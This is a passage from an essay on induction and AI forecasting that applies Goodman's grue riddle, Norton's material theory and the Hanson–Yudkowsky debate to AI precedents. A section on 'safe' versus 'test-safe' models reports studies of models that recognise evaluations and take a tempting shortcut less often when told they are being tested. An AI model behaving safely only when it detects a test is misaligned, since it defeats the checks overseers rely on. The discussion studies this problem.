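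A single case can support one prediction and not another. In a 1983 experiment, Nisbett and other psychologists asked people to imagine meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar tribe on a Pacific island. People concluded that most of the tribe were brown-skinned, but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, because they believed that skin colour varies little within a tribe and weight varies a lot. Similarly, an engineer who measures the power use of one AI chip learns a lot about other chips of that design, while an economist who sees one firm replace its clerks with AI learns much less about other firms.

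Children seem to learn overhypotheses early. Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for four made-up categories of object, using only two examples of each, which had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. After eight weeks, the experimenters showed the children an object from a new category and asked which of three others belonged with it. The children picked the one with the same shape 70 percent of the time, and 65 percent in a repeat of the experiment. Adults do something similar with causes. *Actively learning to learn causal relationships* (2022) found that people carry general beliefs about how causes work from one task to the next when the tasks are abstractly similar.

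What past cases can teach also depends on how they are spread across groups. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 64 marbles from bags that each held a single colour. When the marbles came from only two bags, 32 from each, the model's predictions were fairly confident about those two bags but not about bags in general. It learned most about whether bags are uniform from two marbles from each of 32 bags. It learned nothing about uniformity from one marble from each of 64 bags, because there was no second marble from the same bag to compare it with. Similarly, a history that records one outcome for each technology, such as that printing and electricity both became governable, cannot show whether a technology that is easy to govern early on stays that way. That would require at least one early and one late observation of each technology.

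Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Learning What is Similar*, describe a related process they call second-order induction. First-order induction estimates the chance of an event from how often it happened in similar cases, and second-order induction uses the same cases to learn what counts as similar. They propose that people judge a measure of similarity by how well it would have predicted each past case from the others.

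One of their examples is Poland's break with the Soviet bloc in 1989. Revolts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 had failed, but both came before *glasnost*, the Soviet policy of openness. To decide whether the policy is relevant to predicting the next revolt, they score success as 1 and failure as 0, predict each revolt from the average of the other similar ones, and add up the squared errors. If the policy is irrelevant, all three revolts count as similar. The prediction is then 1/2 for Hungary, 1/2 for Czechoslovakia and 0 for Poland, and the total error is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 1.5. If only revolts from the same period, before or after *glasnost*, count as similar, Hungary and Czechoslovakia predict each other perfectly. Poland has no similar case, so its prediction is 1/2 by default, and the total error is only 1/4. The policy therefore counts as relevant, and the record for the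 next revolt is one success in one attempt instead of one in three. If Poland's revolt had also failed, ignoring the policy would have given no errors, and people would have had no reason to think a new era had begun.

This describes well what people do when they argue about whether AI has started a new era, but it does not solve Goodman's riddle. The variable "took place in a year ending in 9" also separates Poland from the other two, and it gives exactly the same errors as the Soviet policy variable. The method chooses among the variables someone has listed, and it cannot choose between two that agree in every past case.

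Errors in predicting past cases also cannot show whether a variable matters if it has never varied. No past technology has been more capable than people at almost everything, so including that capability as a variable does not change the errors. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest dropping such variables by convention, to save memory and effort. That is sensible, but it is no evidence that the variable will not matter once it takes a new value.

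The hierarchical models have a similar limit. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes how these models explain a person's starting assumptions as learned at a higher level. But Kemp and colleagues fix the top level of their model in advance and say that some overhypotheses must be innate. To end the regress, they propose adding levels until the highest one is simple enough to be plausibly innate.

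### Four descriptions of AI

An AI system fits many descriptions at once. Goodman's solution suggests comparing them by their records and by what they inherit.

| Description | What people have successfully projected | What it inherits from |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Loose patterns, such as falling costs as makers gain experience | "Human product", which supports few predictions |
| Software | Cheap, exact copying, with the same faults in every copy | "Stored information" |
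| Trained neural network | Better average performance with more data and computation, and errors on unfamiliar inputs | "Software" and "statistical model" |
| More capable than humans | Results on single tasks, such as arithmetic and chess | Comparisons such as "stronger than a horse" |

"Technology" is the oldest of the four terms and probably the least useful for detailed predictions, because the things it covers have little in common. "Trained neural network" has a much shorter record, but people have used it to make many specific predictions that turned out to be accurate.

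The value of a description also depends on what someone wants to predict. "Software" is a very good description for predicting that a stolen AI model will be easy to copy. It is worse for predicting that engineers will be able to repair the model by finding the faulty line of code. Engineers have repaired much other software that way, but nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line, so "neural network" is a better guide to repair than the broader description "software".

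"More capable than humans" has almost no record if it means more capable at nearly everything, and it inherits only limited support from related predicates. When engines could do a horse's work for less money, owners stopped using horses. Employers might treat people similarly, although people, unlike horses, can vote and own machines. But that history concerns what happens to the weaker party's job. It has no bearing on whether a machine will do what its owner wants, because being stronger than a horse never made an engine disobey its owner.

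### "Safe" and "safe when tested"

AI developers test whether their models behave safely and use the results to predict how they will behave in real use. Suppose we call a model "test-safe" if it behaves safely whenever it can tell someone is testing it, and unsafely otherwise. If the model recognizes every test, each test it passes fits both "safe" and "test-safe", just as every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue". But the two descriptions lead to opposite predictions about real use.

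A model may be able to detect a test and respond to it, whereas the date in Goodman's grue example has no effect on an emerald. Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that whether an inference of this kind is sound depends on what the observed cases would have been like under other conditions. Someone who has seen only cooked lobsters, all of them red, should not conclude that live ones are red if they know that the cooked ones would not have been red uncooked. Similarly, if a model behaved safely only because it recognized a test, its results are not evidence that it will behave safely when it does not think it is being tested.

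Models are getting better at recognizing tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored its predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

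Evidence is mixed on whether models that recognize a test act differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and others that when a reasoning model's output states that it is being tested, this has little effect on its behavior. By contrast, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit records, the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

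One way to find out is to change what the model believes about its situation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that contained a tempting shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, four days earlier peralice had described an ability that AI models then lacked, and the new model turned out to have it. The step from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 was much smaller than the step from present models to ones that surpass people at nearly everything.

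A larger comparison at OpenAI complicates the idea of "test-safe". Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its behaviour substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. So the description that matters may be "understands correctly what the test is about", which nobody would have thought to put on the list. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured, so that experiment cannot separate the effect of being told about a test from the effect of being told its purpose.

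Some evaluators have already stopped projecting "passes safety tests". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested. Others try to remove the difference between tests and real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* builds its tests from real conversations, with identifying details removed. These tests should resemble next month's use of a model, but conversations with today's models may be poor samples of what people will ask of far more capable ones.

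The evaluator that declined had a specific reason for refusing the precedent, so it would not count as an inductive skeptic. Experiments like those above can test whether that reason applies to a given model, but no such experiment can test whether the date in Goodman's riddle matters to the color of emeralds.

### Who is using the grue-like predicate?

Some people expect AI to follow the path of earlier technologies only until it surpasses human abilities. An opponent could accuse them of projecting a predicate like grue, namely "stays under human control if less capable than people, and escapes it otherwise". Every earlier technology fits that predicate, but also fits the simpler "stays under human control".

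The believer in a threshold can make the same accusation in return. "The more capable side controls the less capable" also fits every earlier technology, because people have always been the more capable side. If we project this description, we should expect people to lose control of an AI that surpasses them, and we can say so without mentioning a threshold. In these terms, the opponent expects a break, from control by the more capable side to control by the less capable side. The two accusations are symmetrical, as "green" and "grue" are.

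Goodman would compare the records of the two descriptions. "Stays under human control" has a long record with tools, but none of those tools was more capable than people at almost everything. "The more capable side controls the less capable" has some support from our dealings with animals, but as a universal claim it has counterexamples. Company owners direct engineers who know far more than they do, and babies get adults to look after them. Neither description seems to me good enough for a confident prediction.

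A break in a pattern isn't suspicious in itself. "Liquid above 0°C and solid below it" has the same form as grue, with a temperature in place of a date, and it accurately describes pure water at ordinary pressure. We know that cooling slows the molecules until the attraction between them holds them in place. Nearly every other liquid also freezes at some temperature, which could have led Hume's Indian prince to suspect that water does. Chemists can also predict how much adding salt lowers the freezing point. Someone who said that water will be solid at room temperature from 2030 onwards could not point to any way the year affects water.

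So a person who expects AI to diverge at a threshold needs to name something that happens there and would change the outcome. "Is more capable" is too vague. "Can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each" is much better, because it would explain why a method of control that worked on earlier systems stopped working, and researchers can measure it in existing systems. Someone who denies the threshold then has to argue that the named cause is absent, too weak, or something people have dealt with before.

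A person who rejects precedents only because AI is new has not named a cause that would make AI differ from them. Like the date in the definition of grue, "new" only separates observed cases from unobserved ones. Anyone who accepts newness as a reason to reject precedents about AI has no way to object to describing bread as "nourishing if baked before tomorrow, and poisonous otherwise".

### Objections to entrenchment

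Entrenchment looks like an accident of language. If our ancestors had spoken of grue and bleen, "grue" would have the long record, and under Goodman's rule we would expect blue emeralds. Part of this objection has an answer. A class of things becomes entrenched whatever word people use for it, so translating our predictions into French changes nothing. We can't answer the rest by saying that people kept the predicates that worked, because until 2030 people who project "grue" have exactly the same successes as people who project "green". In the 1960s, Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that the theory fails to solve the riddle. I think entrenchment can at most break ties. It would be strange if the chance of losing control of AI depended on whether journalists habitually called it a technology or an alien mind.

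A second objection is that the rule favours old vocabulary. "Electron" once had no record, and physics would have suffered if scientists had refused to project it. Goodman can reply that new words inherit entrenchment, that they need it only when they conflict with older ones, and that a counterexample refutes an old hypothesis however entrenched its terms are. "Trained neural network" acquired a respectable record in a few decades. The reply is weaker when there is no evidence yet. The rule would then favour "technology" over "system more capable than people" in every conflict, simply because "technology" is older. That would settle the dispute over thresholds in favour of those who deny them, even though we would have learned nothing about AI.

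Quine, who traced induction to an inborn sense of similarity, proposed a different test in 1969. He held that a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of some kind, and that things of a kind are similar to one another. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. Chemists can also explain what the green ones have in common. Emeralds are crystals of the mineral beryl, and traces of chromium or vanadium make them green. The traces have this effect whether or not anyone has examined the stone, and however often people have used the word "green". This seems to me a better answer than entrenchment, although people have to use induction to learn which kinds there are.

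On this view, "AI" is a doubtful predicate because it covers chess programs, spam filters and language models, which work very differently inside. Language models with similar designs, training methods and data are closer to being a kind, and observations of some of them should be a fair guide to others. Kemp and colleagues extended their model so that it could discover kinds for itself. They gave it two categories of solid object and two of non-solid substance, with two examples of each category. It sorted the categories into the two kinds, then grouped new solid objects by shape and new substances by material. The model needed only eight examples to do this, but there are no examples yet of AI systems that surpass people at nearly everything.

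## Norton's material theory and the facts that license predictions about AI

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that every good induction rests on facts about its own subject and not on a general rule. Chemists, for example, can explain why emeralds are green without a general theory of which predicates are projectible. If Norton is right, people who disagree about a precedent for AI are disagreeing about a particular fact and can look for evidence about it.

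### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, starts from two inferences that go from "some" to "all". The first infers that all samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C because some do, and the second infers that all samples of wax melt at 91°C because some do. The first is so secure that chemists publish an element's melting point after measuring a few samples. The second is fragile, and beeswax, which melts at about 63°C, is a counterexample.

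All samples of bismuth consist of the same element, and this fixes their melting point whatever their shape or location. "Wax" is a generic name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which melt at different temperatures. A licensing fact, which Norton calls a "material postulate", is the particular fact about a domain that warrants an induction in it. For bismuth, the licensing fact is that samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties. Some elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points, so the inference could still fail, as any induction could.

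Norton argues that we cannot repair the rule by allowing the step from "some" to "all" only when things are uniform. He says nobody can explain "uniform" here without mentioning facts about bismuth and wax, except as "such that the inference works", which is circular. He replies similarly to Quine, who wanted projectible predicates to pick out natural kinds. Scientists learn which kinds there are from their current theories, and no general account tells them in advance.

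Norton sums up his view in the slogan "All induction is local". He argues that no single principle can support every induction, because one general enough to cover them all would be too vague to support any, and a more specific one would fail in some cases. Bertrand Russell, for example, listed five postulates behind scientific inference, including one that denied action at a distance. Norton points out that if all induction needed that postulate, induction would be impossible in any universe where things act on each other at a distance.

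Norton (2019), in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*, gives the example of inferring from past snowy winters that future winters will be snowy. The inference is good where the climate is stable and bad where it is warming, regardless of what anyone believes about the climate.

A licensing fact can also make up for a very small sample. Marie Curie had prepared only a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride when she reported that its crystals look exactly like those of barium chloride. Other scientists accepted that this held for all radium chloride because crystallographers had already established that each substance has a characteristic crystal form. Nobody generalized from the sample's weight or its location in Paris, because no such fact covered those properties. So even a few precedents, such as Robin Hanson's four jumps in economic growth, could support a prediction about AI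 if a licensing fact connected them.

### Moving the risk from a rule to a fact

Any induction can lead to a false conclusion. Norton argues that we can hardly judge this risk when the induction relies on a general rule, such as "what has happened so far will continue". Once we identify the fact that licenses the induction, we can ask how well the evidence supports that fact and collect more evidence. For instance, people had long noticed that the tides follow the moon and suspected that the moon causes them. This conclusion became much safer after Newton, because astronomers could also test his theory of gravitation on planets and comets.

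In the limiting case, the evidence and the licensing fact together entail the conclusion. Newton considered forces towards the sun that weaken with distance *r* as 1/*rⁿ*. He proved that, for nearly circular orbits, the value of *n* determines how fast the orbit's long axis rotates. Astronomers observed that the axes stay fixed, so *n* must be 2. This step is a deduction, because Newton had already taken the inductive risk when he accepted his laws of motion.

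Norton applies the same idea to fitting curves. Scientists say they choose the simplest curve that fits their data, but what they count as simple depends on what they think produced the data. They readily try an exponential curve for growth and a sine curve for a cycle. A forecaster who extends a doubling curve for AI is likewise relying on whatever has caused the doubling. If the cause is that companies keep buying more chips, the forecaster should find out how long those companies can afford to.

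Norton also gives a chemical example that bears on claims about what AI will never do. People had always failed both to turn lead into gold and to make organic matter out of inorganic matter, and the two records looked alike. Modern chemistry showed that the first task was impossible, at least by chemical methods, while the second had failed only because people hadn't found the right method. If every AI system so far has failed at some task, that record alone doesn't show whether the task is impossible for AI or whether people haven't yet found the right method.

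### The fact of analogy

Norton explains analogies between different domains in the same way. A fact that covers both domains, which he calls the fact of analogy, warrants the inference from one to the other. In 1610, Galileo saw bright points on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and saw them later merge with the lit part. On earth, the rising sun lights up mountain peaks while the plains are still dark. He inferred that the moon has mountains too and estimated their height. The fact of analogy is that sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows in the same way on both bodies. The inference does not depend on how much else the earth and the moon have in common. The moon's dark patches also looked like seas, but no similar fact connected their appearance with water, and they contain no water.

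Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule for analogies and that Norton's account works well for Galileo. But he objects that people often discover the fact of analogy only at the end of an inquiry. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. This makes it plausible that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes whose edges have the same total length, and a mathematician can see this before finding a theorem that covers both cases. Bartha also mentions nineteenth-century physicists puzzled that hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. They compared the atoms to tuning forks and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms vibrate like tuning forks, and the idea eventually failed, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to try.

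Norton (2020), in *Author's Responses*, answers that he is explaining what makes an analogical inference good, not how scientists find one. Scientists need not know the fact of analogy, just as people can make valid deductions without having studied logic. But if there is no such fact, the inference is a fallacy. The hydrogen frequencies have a quantum origin, so he accepts that the physicists' inference was unwarranted.

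Bartha and Norton are judging partly different things, since Bartha asks when an analogy makes an idea worth investigating and Norton asks when it gives real support to a conclusion. An AI analogy that passes Bartha's test but fails Norton's is a good reason to start a research project but a bad basis for a forecast. Norton's verdict on the physicists also relied on quantum theory, which came later. A forecaster has to judge without hindsight how likely it is that the fact of analogy exists.

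### From electricity to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor found no reference class for human extinction through AI, but they do use history to predict how fast AI will change the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that electricity did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their factories around production lines, reorganized the work, and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades as well. Using history for one question and not the other is consistent because the two predictions need different licensing facts.

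"Technologies spread slowly" would be a poor licensing fact because "technology", like "wax", covers very different things. A better candidate is that firms gain much from a widely useful technology only after they reorganize their work around it, which takes many years. This could be true of both AI and electricity even if they differ in other ways. The table lists some reasons reorganizing might take long and what would remove each one.

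| Why adoption could be slow | What would cancel the reason |
|---|---|
| Firms have to discover by trial and error how to use AI well | AI systems fit into existing jobs as new employees do, or plan the reorganization themselves |
| Firms have to replace buildings and machines | AI runs on computers and networks that firms already have |
| Laws and professional rules require people to make or approve decisions | Regulators and courts accept decisions by AI |
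| Old firms survive without changing | New firms built around AI take their customers |

Part of the second reason no longer applies, because people already have computers and anyone with a web browser can start using a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor report that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas only 20 percent had adopted personal computers within three years. They add that the comparison doesn't account for how much people use each technology or how expensive the first computers were. They cite an estimate that people used generative AI in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. We would expect this pattern if people can try AI quickly but need much longer to reorganize their work around it.

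But these figures are from 2024, when most users had chatbots that answered questions. They are weak evidence about agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Norton's book *The Material Theory of Induction* has an example of how technology can remove a licensing fact. Everyone so far has been born of a mother, and biology licenses us to expect the same of the next person. If scientists learned to create people from synthetic DNA without a pregnancy, the same inference would become a fallacy. The electricity inference has a similar weakness, because it relies on how slowly people reorganize firms, and AI, unlike an electric motor, might do some of the reorganizing.

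Economists could test this specific reason for doubting the precedent by comparing how long firms take to reorganize with and without AI agents. The results may differ between industries. A hospital that needs legal approval for each new use of AI could take as long as the old factories did, even if software companies reorganize in months.

### From current models to the next ones

People also infer that because current AI models fail in some way, the next models will fail in the same way if developers train them similarly. This looks more like the bismuth inference, since successive models from one company often have similar designs and training data. But "similarly" is as vague as "uniform" was. The inference depends on the new training keeping whatever causes the failure, and different failures have different causes.

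Suppose a developer trains a model to score as highly as possible on questions, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know", so training encourages it to guess. If the developer scores the next model in the same way, we have good reason to expect it to guess too, even if it is much larger. If the developer instead deducts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.125 points on average, and guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 20 percent. Expecting the old failure would then be a mistake, even if everything else about the training stayed the same.

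When nobody has identified the cause, a single new version can overturn a prediction. In peralice's experiment with Anthropic's Fable, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark barely changed how often version 5.1 took a tempting shortcut, but made version 5.2 take it much less often. As with Curie's sample, only some properties carried over. Anyone who had concluded from 5.1 that such a line makes little difference would have been wrong about 5.2, but right to expect that it would still take the shortcut sometimes.

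The experiment also shows why one measured failure rate may not be enough to predict the behaviour of even a single model. Fable 5.2 failed at different rates with and without the added line, much as sulphur has more than one melting point. A forecaster who had tested the model only with the line would have badly underestimated how often it took the shortcut without it.

Other patterns have held across several companies. In the 2026 comparison EvalDetectBench, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all better at recognizing tests than the models before them. A pattern shared by three companies is better evidence than one found at a single company, but without knowing its cause, we can't tell which change in training would stop it. If better recognition comes from greater general ability, it should continue as models improve, but if it comes from descriptions of safety tests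 in the training data, a developer could reduce it by removing those descriptions.

AI models also differ from samples of bismuth because developers try to remove known failures from the next model, while chemists don't alter the next sample in response to the last measurement. A well-known failure may therefore be a worse guide to the next model than an obscure one whose cause nobody is trying to remove.

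The inference from current models to the next ones is more like the bismuth case if someone has identified the cause of a failure and knows that the next training run will keep that cause. The inference from electricity is more like the wax case, because firms, industries and widely useful technologies vary so much. It could still be reasonable for a narrow group, such as hospitals under one set of rules, just as wax from a single batch melts at much the same temperature. But people outside an AI company often don't know what has changed in training, so for them the inference about the next model may be hardly safer than the one from electricity.

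### What someone who rejects a precedent is claiming

On Norton's theory, a person who rejects electricity as a precedent for AI is claiming that a licensing fact is missing. They might think, for example, that firms will not need years to reorganize around AI. This claim has no bearing on the melting point of bismuth or on whether bread will be nourishing. Someone could reject every historical precedent for AI in this way, one by one, and still trust chemists, bakers and their own experience. They would have to revise only predictions that depend on the facts they deny. If they think organizations in general are no longer slow to change, for example, they should also expect governments to adopt reforms faster.

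Newness alone doesn't show that a licensing fact is missing. We can predict the melting point of a bar of bismuth refined this morning because the licensing fact covers every sample of the element. But someone who defends a precedent about AI by saying only that all predictions rely on the past hasn't shown that a licensing fact exists.

Someone who claims that no facts license predictions about AI still cannot predict anything about it, which is the local conclusion. But that claim is very hard to believe, because the physics of computer chips applies whatever program they run.

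### A regress of facts

People learn most licensing facts by induction, and those inductions need licensing facts too. Sober thought this regress led back to skepticism. Norton answers by comparing it with the regress that faces anyone who relies on general rules. They would have to justify one rule with a second rule that applies to the successes of the first, then justify the second with a third, and so on forever. Scientists never do this, but they constantly support one fact with another. In 2003, Norton suggested that the chain of facts might end in "brute facts of experience". He claimed only that nobody had shown the regress to be harmful.

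In a later book, Norton quotes two critics who found this inadequate. The philosopher John Worrall objected that "the accreditational buck has to stop somewhere". If justification ends with particular observations, somebody must have made a first step from particular facts to a general claim, and we still need to know what justified that step. Kelly made a similar objection about the first piece of inductive knowledge. He finds Norton's theory attractive as an account of how scientists reason, but points out that a traditional philosopher would deny that induction is local "all the way down". For example, Kelly trusts *The Wall Street Journal* more than the *National Enquirer* because of what he knows about the two papers, but the traditional philosopher would say that this preference ultimately rests on much more general norms about evidence, which don't depend on facts about newspapers.

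Norton gives a fuller defence in his later book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024). He denies that each licensing fact has to rest on a more general one. He had already argued in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* (2013) that Hume's problem returns only if inductive support must follow such a hierarchy. In a mature science, he says, the facts support one another in many directions.

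Norton's main example is the claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. The conservation of energy licenses this claim, and the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz explained the evidence for conservation in a lecture in the winter of 1862–63. He covered falling weights, steam engines, melting ice, fermentation and batteries, each supported by its own experiments. Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² later connected the conservation of energy with the conservation of mass, so evidence for either now supports the other. This support is circular, but Norton argues that circularity is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the truth undetermined.

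On the first step, Norton says that scientists can provisionally adopt a general claim and use it to license an induction. They must then find evidence for the claim or give up the induction. He also accuses Kelly of confusing logic with knowledge, since a fact can make evidence support a conclusion even if nobody yet knows that fact.

Kelly had anticipated this last move. If the right facts only have to exist, whether or not anyone has reason to believe in them, then people who follow general rules can say the same. Their rules would be justified as long as the world happens to suit them, and they would escape Hume's problem too. This is a serious difficulty for Norton's claim that his theory escapes Hume while its rivals don't. He can still say that the usual rules are worse than unproven, because they lead to false conclusions for most of the predicates one could put into them. But that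 objection doesn't give a skeptic any reason to think that facts that have supported one another until now will still hold tomorrow.

People who argue about AI precedents don't need to settle this, since Hume's problem threatens both sides equally.

### When nobody knows a licensing fact

On some questions about AI, such as how an economy run by systems more capable than people would grow, nobody has yet identified a well-supported fact that would license a prediction. The physicist and philosopher Richard Dawid argued in 2015 that we can sometimes make good inductions even when we know of no such fact. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, describes Dawid's example, which uses an imaginary dome that Norton invented.

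The dome is perfectly smooth and shaped so that Newton's laws allow a tiny mass at rest on the top to stay there forever, or to slide off in any direction after any length of time. The laws assign no probabilities to these outcomes. If the mass waited 16.8 seconds and then slid off along the same path in each of 20,000 trials, it would seem reasonable to expect the same in the next trial, although nothing in the physics licenses that prediction.

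Norton replies that the results might lead us to doubt the physics, in which case a better theory could supply the fact that licenses the prediction. If we remain certain that the physics is complete, we have no reason to expect the pattern to continue. He compares this to a gambler who knows that a roulette wheel is fair and sees it land on black 20,000 times. Peden objects that the gambler knows black has a probability of one half on every spin, whatever happened before, while the physics of the dome provides no probability.

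Peden nevertheless thinks that Norton's theory can allow the prediction. Whatever share of all the trials ends in this way, more than 99 percent of the possible sets of 20,000 trials have a share within one percentage point of it. This fact about the finite collection of trials gives us a reason to treat the observed ones as representative. We would lose that reason if we learned, for example, that a laboratory assistant had recorded only the trials that fitted the pattern.

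This defence gives little help with the hardest questions about AI. Peden assumes that our descriptions are already suitable for induction, but people who disagree about AI often disagree about whether they are. We also know that current models are not a representative sample of a collection that includes far more capable ones.

Another response, which the philosopher Alan Baker has proposed for induction generally, is to treat a general rule as the default until someone finds a reason against it. Norton answers that a default makes sense only if it is right most of the time, and that "all observed Fs have been G, so the next F will be G" is nearly always wrong if F and G can be anything. So someone who expects people to keep control of AI because they have controlled every earlier technology can't demand that others accept the prediction until they disprove it. The same applies to someone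 who expects people to lose control because the more capable side usually wins.

Norton's provisional claims are more useful here. A researcher could assume, for instance, that a certain kind of failure becomes steadily rarer as models get larger, use this to predict the failure rate of a much larger model, and check the assumption on each new model in between. Until those checks are made, the prediction is no better supported than the assumption. If the failure suddenly becomes more common at some size, the researcher has to withdraw the prediction. Extending the pattern beyond the largest model tested remains difficult, but the researcher knows what evidence to look for next.

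People who agree on all the facts might still disagree about what to infer from them. Steel, in *The Facts of the Matter*, argues that the main controversies about induction are over its proper standards and aims, and that Norton needs to explain how these depend on the particular case. An investor and a government could accept the same evidence about how slowly firms reorganize. The investor, who wants the most likely date for AI's large economic effects, might plan for decades of gradual change. The government, which wants to be ready if the change comes early, might prepare for it to happen within five years, because preparing too late would harm it much more than preparing too early.

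## Whether reasoning from mechanisms avoids reliance on the past

Many people who reject historical precedents for AI still predict what it will do. They say they reason from how AI systems work, not from what happened with steam engines or printing presses. If they can do this without assuming that AI resembles anything observed, then the first step of the collapse argument, that every prediction needs such an assumption, is false.

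### The weak inside view

*The Weak Inside View* (Yudkowsky 2008) recommends different methods for different problems. When each part of a thing behaves in a precisely predictable way, people can calculate what the whole will do even if nothing like it has existed, as engineers did when they plotted the path of the first moon rocket before its launch. When a problem is one of many with similar causes, such as predicting when homework will be finished, people do better to rely on the record of past cases. But when something new changes the causes themselves, Yudkowsky thinks the record fails too. The best a forecaster can do then is take what he calls the weak inside view, which means picturing the causal process and drawing "loose, qualitative conclusions", and only where the considerations point strongly one way.

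His main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2008 he did not object to extending the trend to 2015, but he did object to extending it past the arrival of superintelligent AI. Human thought had helped cause the doubling, and engineers' brains had run at the same speed throughout. He expected progress to speed up if minds a million times faster took over the engineers' work, but he did not predict by how much, or whether it would still be exponential.

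This is a specific reason for distrusting a precedent, but a forecaster who uses it still has to rely on the past. In the comments on *The Weak Inside View*, a reader objected that engineers already needed more help from computers to design each new generation of chips, and that this help only maintained the old pace of doubling because the remaining problems were harder. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know how to resolve the disagreement. To weigh faster designers against harder problems, a forecaster has to know how quickly the problems have been getting harder, and the evidence for that comes from past chips.

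### Hanson's demand for a track record

Hanson replied the next day, in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, that he and Yudkowsky were both using abstractions, which leave out some details to bring out others. A hammer and a mask may be alike in texture and colour, which helps someone who wants to hang both on a wall but not someone working out how hard the hammer is to carry. So Hanson thought it unhelpful to call one comparison "deep" and another "surface" without saying what the comparison was for. His own abstractions came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. He thought Yudkowsky had made up his own, and that few others had tried using them.

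In the comments on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson questioned the terms "intelligence" and "self-improving". He asked what details they leave out, why omitting those details is reasonable here, and how well other people who relied on the terms had done. The question about details matters because Hanson suspects that "intelligence" isn't one thing. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If so, an AI that improved one of its tools might be no better at improving the rest.

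Self-improving programs already had a small record in 2008, and Yudkowsky mentioned two cases from it. Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules, eventually stopped making progress. An optimizing compiler rewrites programs so that they run faster. Running it on its own code produces a faster compiler that makes the same improvements as before, so repeating the process gains nothing. Yudkowsky reasonably concluded from these past programs that what matters is how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next.

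In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson accepted that the ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in an AI's growth. But dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. He therefore thought one more factor was unlikely to cause another such speedup, unless tested ideas about growth gave a reason to think this one was special. He added that these ideas should guide us until we see substantial self-improvement in AI. Developers now use AI systems to help build the next ones, so evidence about self-improvement is accumulating.

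Yudkowsky answered part of this well. Hanson had said that the burden of carrying a tool depends on its volume and mass. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either, but anyone who imagines fitting it into a toolkit can see that it would be a nuisance. We can therefore use causal reasoning to discover that a familiar abstraction leaves out something important. Yudkowsky also argued that putting brains, farming, industry and AI into one class already assumes most of Hanson's conclusion, and that justifying the class requires causal reasoning.

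The claim that AI is unlike anything before could be checked against a track record. In an exchange that Yudkowsky (2005) quotes in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson proposed collecting past predictions of events said to be unlike anything else and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had picked this class with a good idea of what he would find in it, and asked why they shouldn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't explain how to check the weak inside view. In 2008 Yudkowsky wondered how such reasoning had done in the past when it conflicted with a trend, and had trouble thinking of a case.

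### An argument taken apart

According to one common argument from mechanisms, AI labor can grow faster than human labor because trained AI systems can be copied and can share what they learn. No earlier technology appears in this argument. The table divides it into seven links.

| Link | What kind of claim it is | How well people have tested it |
|---|---|---|
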